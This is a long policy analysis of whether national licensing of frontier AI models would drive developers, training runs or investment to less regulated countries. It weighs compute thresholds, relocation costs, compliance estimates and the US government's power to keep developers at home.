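# Whether National Frontier AI Licensing Pushes Development to Less Regulated Jurisdictions

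## What it would mean for licensing to push AI development abroad

Under proposed frontier AI licensing, a developer would need a government's approval before training or releasing one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Supporters argue that a failure could hurt many people and that punishing the company afterwards would come too late, which is also why governments license drug makers, airlines and power stations. Opponents argue that if one country requires licenses and others do not, development will move to the others, and the licensing country will lose an industry without becoming any safer. They name China, the Gulf states and the offshore subsidiaries of existing companies as the destinations.

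Whether licensing would push AI development abroad depends on what the developer would move, which law it would escape by doing so, and what the move would cost.

### What a developer needs, and what can cross a border

Developers create a frontier model in a training run, which usually occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The run sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes two stages of training: pretraining, in which the model learns the patterns of a huge body of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

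Model weights are the easiest part to move abroad, because they are a file. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that after Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted copies on several websites within a week. Data centres and power supplies cannot be moved, and frontier developers now need them on a very large scale. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

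Chips can be flown abroad, subject to export rules, but they can't be used until someone has built a data centre to house them. A developer doesn't have to own the chips or be near them. Some of the largest developers mainly rent their computing from other companies, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, and an engineer in San Francisco can start a run on a cluster in another country. Epoch AI estimates that the leading companies probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, although chips scattered among many owners are no substitute for one large connected cluster.

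Money moves easily across borders, but few places can supply as much as AI developers now want. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and taken on roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company is incorporated in Delaware, has its head office in San Francisco and has applied to list on the Nasdaq to raise more. Fortune (2026) notes that a listing gives a company access to the widest possible range of investors. Foreign companies can also list in New York, so raising money there does not by itself require a developer to keep its headquarters in the United States.

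Staff who are willing and can get visas can move, one household at a time, but customers stay where they are. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to Futurum Group, and its customers include eight of the ten largest American companies.

### Licences and compute thresholds

A government can require a licence before a developer trains a model or before it releases one. A deployment licence works like drug approval. The developer may train the model but may not release it widely until it has met safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development licence could require the developer to protect the model's weights against theft and to assess risks before each new training run. They cite the special certificates for experimental aircraft as a precedent. They would reserve both kinds of licence for the highest-risk activities, and thought that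 licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

Either kind needs a test for which models it covers. The usual test is a compute threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes as a simple decision rule under which models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation get more scrutiny. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25. A cluster of 20,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach 10^25 in about two weeks and 10^26 in a little under five months.

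A test based on training computation is attractive because a developer can estimate the computation before the run begins. It can measure the model's capabilities only after training, which is too late for a development licence. The test's weakness is that better methods yield more capability from the same computation. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged this in 2023, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) went further, stating that nearly every major rule in force or in draft assumed that progress comes chiefly from larger pretraining runs.

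Using Epoch AI's estimates for May 2026, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts only three models above the 10^26 FLOP threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. The disclosure matters for relocation as well as safety, because a developer that can reach the frontier while staying below the threshold escapes the law without moving any work abroad.

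The AI Act and the American state laws built on these thresholds require developers to take steps such as assessing risks, reporting incidents and, under the American laws, publishing safety frameworks. They are not licensing laws, because developers do not have to wait for permission. A company's decision to stay where those laws apply is therefore only partial evidence of what it would do under licensing.

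### Four outcomes and three grounds for regulation

"Development goes abroad" can mean four different things. The most drastic is relocation, in which a company moves its headquarters, staff and assets to another country. In offshore training, the company stays but trains its models on machines in another country. The home country then keeps the jobs and most of the tax revenue, but loses whatever control it had from hosting the machines.

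Displacement occurs when foreign developers gain ground because regulated ones have slowed down, even if no developer relocates. How much a slowdown would matter depends on the size of the regulated developers' lead, which is short in some fields. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* places GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run, six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. If approvals delayed the release of every leading closed model by half a year, customers would see most of that gap disappear.

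Withholding means that a developer keeps a model or feature out of a market because of that market's rules, while its laboratories carry on as before. Of the four, it is the mildest for the industry and the most visible to the public. A newspaper may report that the company is "leaving" the country when it has only withheld a product.

Which of these would free a developer from a law depends on why the law applies to it. A place-of-training rule applies when the training computation happens in the country. A headquarters rule applies when the developer or its ultimate parent company has its head office there, as in parts of American export law. A market-access condition applies to any model offered in the country, wherever it was trained, and the EU's duties are the main example. The table covers the combinations, assuming that a company that relocates also moves its training and keeps selling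 in its old home market.

| Outcome | Place-of-training rule | Headquarters rule | Market-access condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Escaped | Escaped | Still applies |
| Offshore training | Escaped | Still applies | Still applies |
| Displacement by a foreign rival | Never applied to the rival | Never applied to the rival | Applies if the rival sells in the country |
| Withholding | Still applies | Still applies | Escaped for that product |

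A government can combine the grounds, and no single step would let a developer escape a licensing law that used all three. Enforcement would be less clear-cut than the legal table, however. For instance, a foreign open-weight model can spread through a country by download without its developer selling anything there.

### When moving pays

A firm gains by moving only if the costs it escapes exceed the cost of the move plus the value of any market it gives up. Over a period of T years, that is:

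(C + D) × T > M + P × T

Here C is the yearly cost of compliance, D the yearly cost of waiting for approvals, M the one-time cost of moving, and P the yearly profit from any market the firm abandons. C and D count only to the extent that the move removes them. If the destination has rules, the cost of complying with them must be subtracted from the left-hand side.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that compliance costs a developer $0.2 billion a year, approval delays cost it another $1 billion a year in lost sales, and moving would cost a one-time $5 billion.

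Under a place-of-training rule, the firm can move, keep its customers and save the whole burden, so P is zero. If compliance were the only cost, the move would pay for itself in 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 years, far too long for a company whose products go out of date in months. With the cost of delay included, it takes 5 ÷ 1.2, or a little over four years. If investors expect a return of 10 percent a year, a permanent annual saving of $0.2 billion is worth only $2 billion today and never repays the $5 billion cost of moving, while an annual saving of $1.2 billion repays it in under six years. On these figures, the case for moving depends much more on how long the regulator takes and how much a developer loses while waiting than on the cost of compliance.

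The cost of moving matters just as much, and it differs greatly between relocating a company and only training abroad. Suppose that sending only the training runs abroad costs $0.5 billion (again an invented figure). Compliance savings alone would cover that cost in two and a half years, and counting the avoided delay as well would shorten this to five months. A rule that applies based on where training takes place could therefore push training runs abroad long before any company relocated.

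Under a market-access condition, the firm saves nothing by spending its $5 billion to settle in another country, because it still owes the same duties on every model it sells in the old one. To escape them, it must also leave that market. If the market brings in $3 billion of profit a year, leaving saves $1.2 billion and forfeits $3 billion, a net loss of $1.8 billion every year. If the market were worth only $1 billion a year, the firm would gain by leaving, but it could stop selling there without moving its offices. So if a pure market-access condition fails, it will probably be because firms withhold their models, and this danger is greatest for countries with small markets.

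The rule leaves out some things that real boards would weigh, such as the chance that the destination will tighten its own laws later or that the home government will respond to a departure by extending its laws abroad. It also does not cover displacement, in which no firm decides to move but rivals gain market share.

### How the worry entered the debate

Licensing had its widest support in 2023, when, according to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models. Some people, including some who favoured regulation, were already worried that it might push development abroad. That July, Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its closing list of open problems included how to avoid "regulatory flight", and it conceded that a regime could be counterproductive if it gave companies a reason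 to move their activities to places with less onerous rules.

Their suggested remedy was to regulate which models people in a jurisdiction can use, which is in effect a condition on market access. People seldom move abroad to use a different model, and companies want to sell to them where they live. This addresses the worry about relocation fairly well for deployment licences. It does less for development licences, which the same paper defends on the ground that a model can do harm before release if it is stolen or used inside the company. A developer that trained a model abroad and kept it for its own research would not be selling it at home, so the condition would not apply.

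The remedy also assumes that developers want to keep access to the country's market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, lists the United Kingdom's relatively small market as a factor that could leave it open to regulatory flight. By 2025, the claim that regulation drives development abroad had become a standard argument against regulation itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which rejects that argument, cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight.

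## The case that strict national rules drive frontier work away

People who warn that strict rules will drive AI development abroad usually predict either that companies will relocate or train offshore, or that foreign rivals will displace them. Politicians often don't make clear which they mean. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes US Vice President JD Vance's warning at a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", which fits either prediction. The two predictions rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

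### Companies will leave or train elsewhere

In a dispute over British copyright law, OpenAI argued that expensive requirements would give developers a reason to train their models outside Britain. Training a model involves copying huge amounts of text and images, and British law has no clear exception that lets commercial developers do this without permission. In December 2024 the British government asked for views on four options, which ranged from leaving the law alone to requiring a licence from the rights holder for every protected work. OpenAI wanted a broad exception. Asked how Britain could persuade developers to train there, it wrote in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that companies decide where to train based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance".

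A copyright licence comes from an author or a record company and a frontier licence would come from a government, but the difference matters little for this argument because both can add cost and delay to training in one country. A developer can avoid either by training in another country if the law covers only domestic training.

OpenAI expected strict rules to drive away data centres and then researchers, who would gather where the training happens. Data centres are long-term commitments, it argued, so companies build them where the law is settled. It credited copyright exceptions in the United States with making its $500 billion Stargate data-centre project there possible. A British researcher who wanted to start a company would compare the laws and costs of several countries before choosing one. OpenAI also predicted that developers would probably "deprioritize the market" if Britain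 demanded more disclosure than other countries.

The British government's consultation document conceded that compulsory copyright licences would make the country "significantly less competitive" and might lead developers to invest elsewhere, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Permission to Learn*, a paper from the British think tank Onward, goes further and predicts an exodus of leading companies, talent and investment. It points out that no developer trains a leading language model in Britain, and that even Stability AI, a London company, does all its training abroad. But it also reports that British industry pays the highest electricity prices in the developed world and that planning rules hold up data centres, so it is unclear how much copyright law contributed to the lack of training in Britain. Stability AI also kept its base in London, so it is an example of offshore training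 rather than relocation.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the outcome, because a broad exception would spare it licence fees. It also opposed applying British copyright rules to models trained in other countries, a measure that would have made training abroad pointless. OpenAI's *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation* (2025) opens its proposals with the line "Laws are set by nations but technologies are borderless." The company had a serious legal objection, because a work might have different owners in Japan and Britain, and a developer training in Japan might not know which to pay. Still, its prediction holds only if British rules don't apply to models trained abroad, and OpenAI was lobbying against applying them.

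Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, makes a similar prediction about safety supervision. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, he considers a proposal to supervise AI laboratories as governments supervise banks. He argues that banks have to submit because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". He does not estimate what relocation would cost, and the comparison holds only if laboratories do not depend on their home country to a similar degree.

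### Why new data centres are easier to move than companies

The argument is much stronger for investment that companies have not yet made. A developer with thousands of employees and working data centres has to abandon or transfer them if it relocates. Moving a data centre that is still only planned costs just the difference in expense between the two possible sites.

If a foreign site cost $0.3 billion more to build than a domestic one, and training there saved $0.2 billion a year in compliance (both figures are invented), the site would recover its extra cost in eighteen months. The $5 billion relocation imagined earlier would take 25 years. If the foreign site also has cheaper power, it may be the better choice from the first day, and even a mild rule at home could decide where the developer builds.

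Suppliers that operate in several countries make it easier for developers to move work abroad. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* reports that Nscale, a British data-centre builder, plans 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across the United Kingdom, Norway and the United States. A customer that disliked one country's rules could ask the same supplier for chips in another, subject to export controls.

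Start-ups are mobile for a similar reason. A new company has few staff, no data centres and perhaps no customers, so its founders can choose a country before they have anything to move. Their mobility matters less for frontier licensing than for copyright. Copyright law affects a start-up's first training run, but a licensing law with the usual compute thresholds would exempt nearly all young companies. It would influence only founders who expected to reach the frontier and planned for it years ahead.

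### Whether companies threaten to leave only to bargain

Sceptics answer that companies always threaten to leave when a government proposes rules, in order to win concessions. This is often true, but the threat may still be real, because a company bargains most effectively with a threat it would be willing to carry out. Whether it would leave depends on whether it would still gain by leaving once the rule was in force.

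A threat to abandon a large market is weak by that test. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its regulations proved too strict. Less than two years later, OpenAI said in its British submission that it was "actively engaged" with the EU's AI Office over how to carry out the disclosure rules. A threat not to build a planned data centre is far more believable, because the company gives up little and can build elsewhere.

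OpenAI carried out something like that threat in April 2026, when it paused Stargate UK, a data center project it had announced the previous September with Nscale and the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI had planned to "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing.

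British observers disagreed about OpenAI's motive for the pause. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, told Computer Weekly that the worries about copyright and energy were real but unlikely to be the only reasons, and suggested that OpenAI might also want to put pressure on ministers. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the appeal to regulation "laughable" because other European countries had similar copyright problems. The project may also not have progressed far before the pause. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project.

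Six months later Microsoft dropped its plans to use another Nscale project, which would be Britain's largest data centre. *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns about the power supply, and Microsoft did not cite any AI rule. Where a company chooses to put new sites reveals more about its intentions than where it has its headquarters, but that choice depends on everything that differs between the sites. A government that loses a data centre will therefore rarely be able to tell how much its AI rules contributed.

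### Foreign rivals will advance while regulated companies wait

Koonin makes the most general version of the displacement argument. He accepts that countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders, for example in hiring or medicine. But he argues that developing more capable models is different because researchers have published the methods, anyone can buy or rent computing power, and "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist". In his view, if one country holds its developers back, others will build the same capabilities.

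He also doubts that other countries would show equal restraint. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count fissile material, but a data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Governments also want AI for military and economic power. He expects that under an international agreement, open societies would comply visibly while authoritarian states would treat compliance as optional. He calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

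Koonin's biography lists universities, BP and the Department of Energy, but no AI company. He supports some regulation. He would require American laboratories to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect, and he would let supervisors require fixes. But he rejects the belief that one country can keep a dangerous capability out of the world by requiring approval before release.

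Koonin's example of an undetectable project is weaker than it looks, because a frontier licence would not cover it. He describes a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, running on a rented cluster, and writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. Projects that occupy gigawatts of capacity are much harder to hide or to buy on a credit card. Koonin's argument about later developments is stronger, because better methods keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires. That supports the claim that others will eventually catch up, but displacement also requires them to do so soon enough to take the regulated companies'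 customers or their lead.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, believes that strict national rules would drive frontier work away. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China", he said in a June 2026 interview covered in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In his view, the US could therefore lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", an approval agency like the one it has for medicines. If a three-month review delayed American progress by three months while China's developers kept going at full speed, it would use up between a third and a half of the lead he describes.

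Sacks had already prevailed once in this argument. In May, Trump postponed an order that would have let companies submit models to the government up to 90 days before release, saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that". Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied the president. Sacks feared that the voluntary scheme would work as a licensing regime in practice. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop advanced models and that the order would have affected. However, Anthropic and OpenAI, which also develop advanced models, had indicated that they supported the order.

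Some influential people in China reject the idea of waiting. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower frontier development, Gao Wen replied that "Development is paramount". Gao directs a Chinese research laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). His remarks suggest a willingness to press ahead but don't show much about how fast Chinese developers can go.

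In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. If rivals can erase an advantage within months, he argues, a country gains little lasting security by giving up safety rules to extend it. Sacks and Abiri can agree on the size of the lead, but they disagree about whether a few months are worth having, which depends on what the leading country could do in that time.

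### Why approval delays may cost more than paperwork

In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), former White House adviser Dean Ball observes that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors match it and profit margins shrink. If a model would lead the market for six months, a 90-day delay in releasing it would remove half of that period. Ball was joining OpenAI around this time (*The Cognitive Revolution*, "Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI"), so he had a stake in the question, but readers can check his reasoning for themselves.

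The argument that delay drives developers away depends on their competitors not having to wait. When every developer that sells in a market faces the same review, each model arrives later, but so do its rivals and successors, so its time as a leading model need not shrink. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that under the voluntary scheme of May 2026 a laboratory that took part "ships later than one that doesn't". A compulsory licence would remove that disadvantage among companies selling in the United States, but not in other countries' markets, where a foreign developer could release first.

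The length of the delay also depends on the type of licence. A deployment licence holds back release, but the developer can build its next model during the review, so a three-month review need not leave it more than three months behind. A development licence can set it back further because the delays can accumulate from one model to the next. If an unregulated developer completes a new generation of models every six months, and a regulated one must first wait three months for permission each time, then after three years the first will have completed six generations and the second four. The regulated developer could avoid most of this loss if the regulator let it apply for its next training run before finishing the current one.

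Critics of strict national rules can point to June 2026, when the American government placed two Anthropic models under export controls. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreigners as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade*, written for investors by the bank UBS, warned that sustained restrictions could encourage companies and governments to use models from outside the United States. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", which writers for Lawfare took as a response to the American action.

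These warnings concern an abrupt intervention rather than a settled licensing system. Ball opens *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) by complaining that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) made the same complaint in July. A licence with published standards and a deadline would still make companies wait, but customers and investors could plan around the delay.

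UBS also raised the risk that foreign developers will copy American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. This complicates the case against delay, because rivals who depend on distillation need access to the American model, and a review that postponed its release would delay them too. Rivals who can reach the frontier by their own methods pose a greater risk of displacement.

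### Which premises each argument needs

| Premise | Companies leave or train abroad | Foreign rivals advance |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers abroad know how to build frontier models | Not needed, since the company brings its own knowledge | Essential |
| Developers can get enough computing power abroad | Essential | Essential |
| New investment moves more easily than existing sites | Essential for offshore training, less so for relocation | Not needed |
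| Start-ups move more easily than established companies | Needed only for claims about future companies | Not needed |
| Approval delays cost more than paperwork | Helpful, but compliance costs may be enough for new sites | Essential, unless other costs slow developers as much |
| Moving the company or its training escapes the rule | Essential | Not needed |
| Other countries do not impose similar rules | Essential for the destination | Essential for the rival's home country and main markets |

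A government can give companies less reason to leave by applying its law to their work abroad. This would not stop foreign developers from displacing them unless the law also bound those developers, and it could make displacement worse because domestic companies would have to follow their home country's rules wherever they compete.

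## The case that frontier developers will stay

A government may be able to keep its frontier developers even if its law does not apply abroad. The commercial argument is that a developer would lose more by leaving than it would save, which can apply wherever developers have their customers, investors and data centres. The political argument is that the government of a leading AI country could stop a developer from leaving. This requires power over those customers, investors and data centres, and the argument's main proponents have the United States in mind.

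### What a departing developer would give up

In early 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from contracts with the Pentagon and defence contractors. Some Europeans began to talk of bringing the company to Europe. In his March essay *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Anton Leicht supported drawing American developers to allied democracies but thought an outright move impossible.

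He thinks people who imagined Anthropic in Paris were picturing a software company whose engineers could work anywhere. In his view, a frontier developer's position depends mostly on the computing power it can use this year and next. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a 2.2-gigawatt American campus, plus capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data-centre deal. The European Union's public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI chips between them. The chips differ in power, so the ratio of seventeen to one is rough, but Europe could not close such a gap quickly. The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" will not operate before 2028. Anthropic also believes the next few years will be decisive, which makes a long wait for new data centres especially damaging to it.

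Leicht compares the United States only with other democracies. He leaves out the Gulf states, which might be able to build faster.

He also points to investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to do so before OpenAI. Moving to Europe would have meant restarting the preparations and probably listing on a smaller exchange. Foreign companies can also list in New York, so this is more an argument about timing than about a permanent tie to the United States. The timing did matter to Anthropic, and Futurum Group described its eventual filing as an attempt to beat OpenAI.

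### Compliance as a share of development cost

AI chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, and research staff for another quarter to half, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A developer would have to pay for both in any country. Moving could save it only the cost of complying with the law, which several estimates put at around 1 percent of development cost or less.

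The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would assign five extra people to internal testing for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, and would fail an outside evaluation once and have to repeat it. Documentation and quality management would cost another €360,000. The total rose much more slowly than the investment in the model. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it was about €0.8 million, or 1.34 percent of a €61 million investment. For a model trained with 10^26, it was €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of nearly €2 billion.

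The Future Society was recommending stricter rules at the time, and its method makes the percentages look small. It counted the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can reuse them for later models. It also left out the cost of waiting for approval, because the draft did not require approval.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher estimates, in which the AI Act costs as much as €400,000 for some systems and adds up to 17 percent to development costs. These estimates and The Future Society's figures could both be right, because a fixed cost is a larger share of a small project's budget. A €400,000 cost is about 17 percent of a €2.4 million project, but only 0.02 percent of a €2 billion one.

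In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sees an advantage in compute thresholds because any developer that can afford to cross one can also afford to comply with the rules. He expects only a few companies to be affected, once or twice a year each. He would eventually let regulators approve training runs in advance, and he doubts that preparing a risk assessment for them would add much work, because companies already assess risks when they plan a run. This argument addresses the work of applying for a licence but not the delay while a developer waits for a decision.

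Even a critic's estimates put the compliance costs of an AI bill far below the cost of training a frontier model. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read a New York bill on frontier models and estimate the work it would create, and their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), he had quoted an official Californian wage figure of about $100 an hour for lawyers. At that rate, the highest estimate comes to roughly $280,000, while the bill covered models costing at least $100 million to train. Guesses by language models are weak evidence, but these would have to be too low by a very large factor before paperwork alone could justify relocation.

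In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated that safety testing and its overhead would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a frontier model. He started from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models, and guessed that a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1 percent overall. He added another 1 percent for the outside audits and chip tracking that safety advocates might ask for next.

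Alexander's figure for training costs looks much too high. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026 models and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. For a $1 billion model, $25 million of testing would equal 2.5 percent of the training cost, or 25 percent if multiplied by ten to account for delay and complexity.

However, a company deciding whether to leave would weigh the regulatory burden against its whole business. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue at almost $17 billion. If Anthropic spent $250 million a year on compliance, ten times Alexander's figure for testing, that would be less than 0.4 percent of its annual revenue at that rate. Leaving would not save all of that money, either. Caroli and Uuk argue in *EU rules for general purpose AI model developers are ready* that the European rules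 reflect what many developers already do, and a developer that would test its models anyway saves nothing on testing by moving.

### Whether oversight has to slow developers down

Small compliance costs are not the whole burden if regulation also slows a company's work. Rohit Krishnan made this objection to Alexander in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He wrote that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but holds the business back by far more than 2.5 percent. Alexander replied that he had already allowed for such friction when he multiplied the cost of testing by ten. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 percent as the extra cost, but he thought friction limited how fast the whole organisation could move. Neither had measured the effect on speed, and neither was discussing a licence that would make a developer stop and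 wait.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues more broadly against the belief that oversight is too burdensome. Abiri argues that the case for dropping safety rules to win an AI race needs three premises: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, removing the rules produces a significant burst of speed, and arriving first makes a country safer overall. He treats warnings that talent and capital will leave as part of the case for the second premise, and thinks companies and politicians exaggerate this risk because it suits them. The debate does include some salesmanship. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which the head of Scale AI told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

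Abiri's most relevant evidence for licensing comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms. He attributes the drop to clear requirements, fixed deadlines and adequate resources. This shows that an approval agency can become much faster, but a 9.9-month review would still take longer than the six-month lead that a new AI model might have.

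Some of his other evidence is weaker. Financial firms that tested products in a supervised British scheme reached the market 40 percent sooner than firms that used the standard approval process. Both groups were regulated, so the difference is little evidence of whether firms would be faster with no regulation. He also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets rather than AI.

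Abiri is more convincing when he draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford to explain why Europe has fallen behind in technology. She blames shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy more than digital regulation. If she is right, a country with deep capital markets and plenty of skilled immigrants could add a fairly strict rule and still be the best place to build an AI company. Abiri accepts that bad rules can do real damage. He says the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost American banks more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

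### Why Washington might not let a developer go

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the fullest version of the political argument. It describes a hypothetical company that wants to escape the American government's power altogether, perhaps because of strict federal rules. Renting computers from Amazon or Microsoft would leave the company exposed to that power, so it would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property.

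The chips would be the hardest to move. Shipping them abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps them, and the president can restrict exports without Congress's approval. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier developer would need to move millions out of large data centres that officials can easily watch. The developer could abandon its chips and buy replacements, but chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them to refuse to sell to it.

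To keep a departing developer from moving its money abroad, the president could use emergency economic powers to freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners. Nearly every major international bank wants to do business in the United States, so most would avoid the developer, which might struggle even to pay salaries.

The author thinks the government could use the same powers to forbid transfers of model weights and other intellectual property. A company could copy the files in secret, but if it then released a very capable model without any sign of a large training run, investigators would suspect it had done so, and its leaders could face arrest. One reader objected that American law did not restrict the export of weights, but the June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models suggest that the government can create such restrictions quickly.

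The argument is weakest on employees. The post accepts that they could leave with their own savings and join foreign companies, but claims without evidence that the knowledge they took with them would not be enough to compete with American developers. If that is wrong, the United States could keep the company and still lose much of its expertise.

It is harder to predict whether a president would use these powers. The author compares a frontier developer leaving to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada, and expects public outcry and immediate action. Companies would then be unable to fight regulation by threatening to relocate. Readers replied that the government was letting Nvidia sell chips to China and that American chips were going into data centres in the Middle East. The author considered this only weak evidence that the government was permissive, because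 chip sales earn profits for American companies and make other countries dependent on American technology, and the government can stop them later. A company that left would take its profits with it and be hard to bring back.

Another reader doubted that developers had anywhere to go, arguing that any country rich enough to host a frontier developer already depends on the United States, China or the EU. A third cited figures showing that American venture capitalists invested $340 billion in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe. Both replies strengthen the commercial argument without depending on a president's willingness to act.

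### A gradual shift of new investment

The reasons for tolerating chip exports also apply to a foreign data centre that an American developer builds or rents. The profits can still go to the United States, the host country comes to rely on American technology, and the US government can restrict future chip shipments. A president who would stop Anthropic from emigrating might therefore still let it train models abroad.

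Redwood Research expects a backlash against gradual moves too. The post's author cites a Biden-era rule, since rescinded, that required companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States. In a footnote, the author concedes having found no good figures on where every frontier company's computing power is located, and relies instead on the observation that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The missing figures matter because a ban on exporting chips would not recover those already abroad.

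One reader pointed out that, beyond about two years, where today's chips are will matter less than where companies install new ones. This is plausible, since *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If a developer's stock of chips grew at that rate, today's chips would be only about a sixth of its total after two years. The developer could shift most of its computing abroad by putting most of its new chips there, without moving any existing machines.

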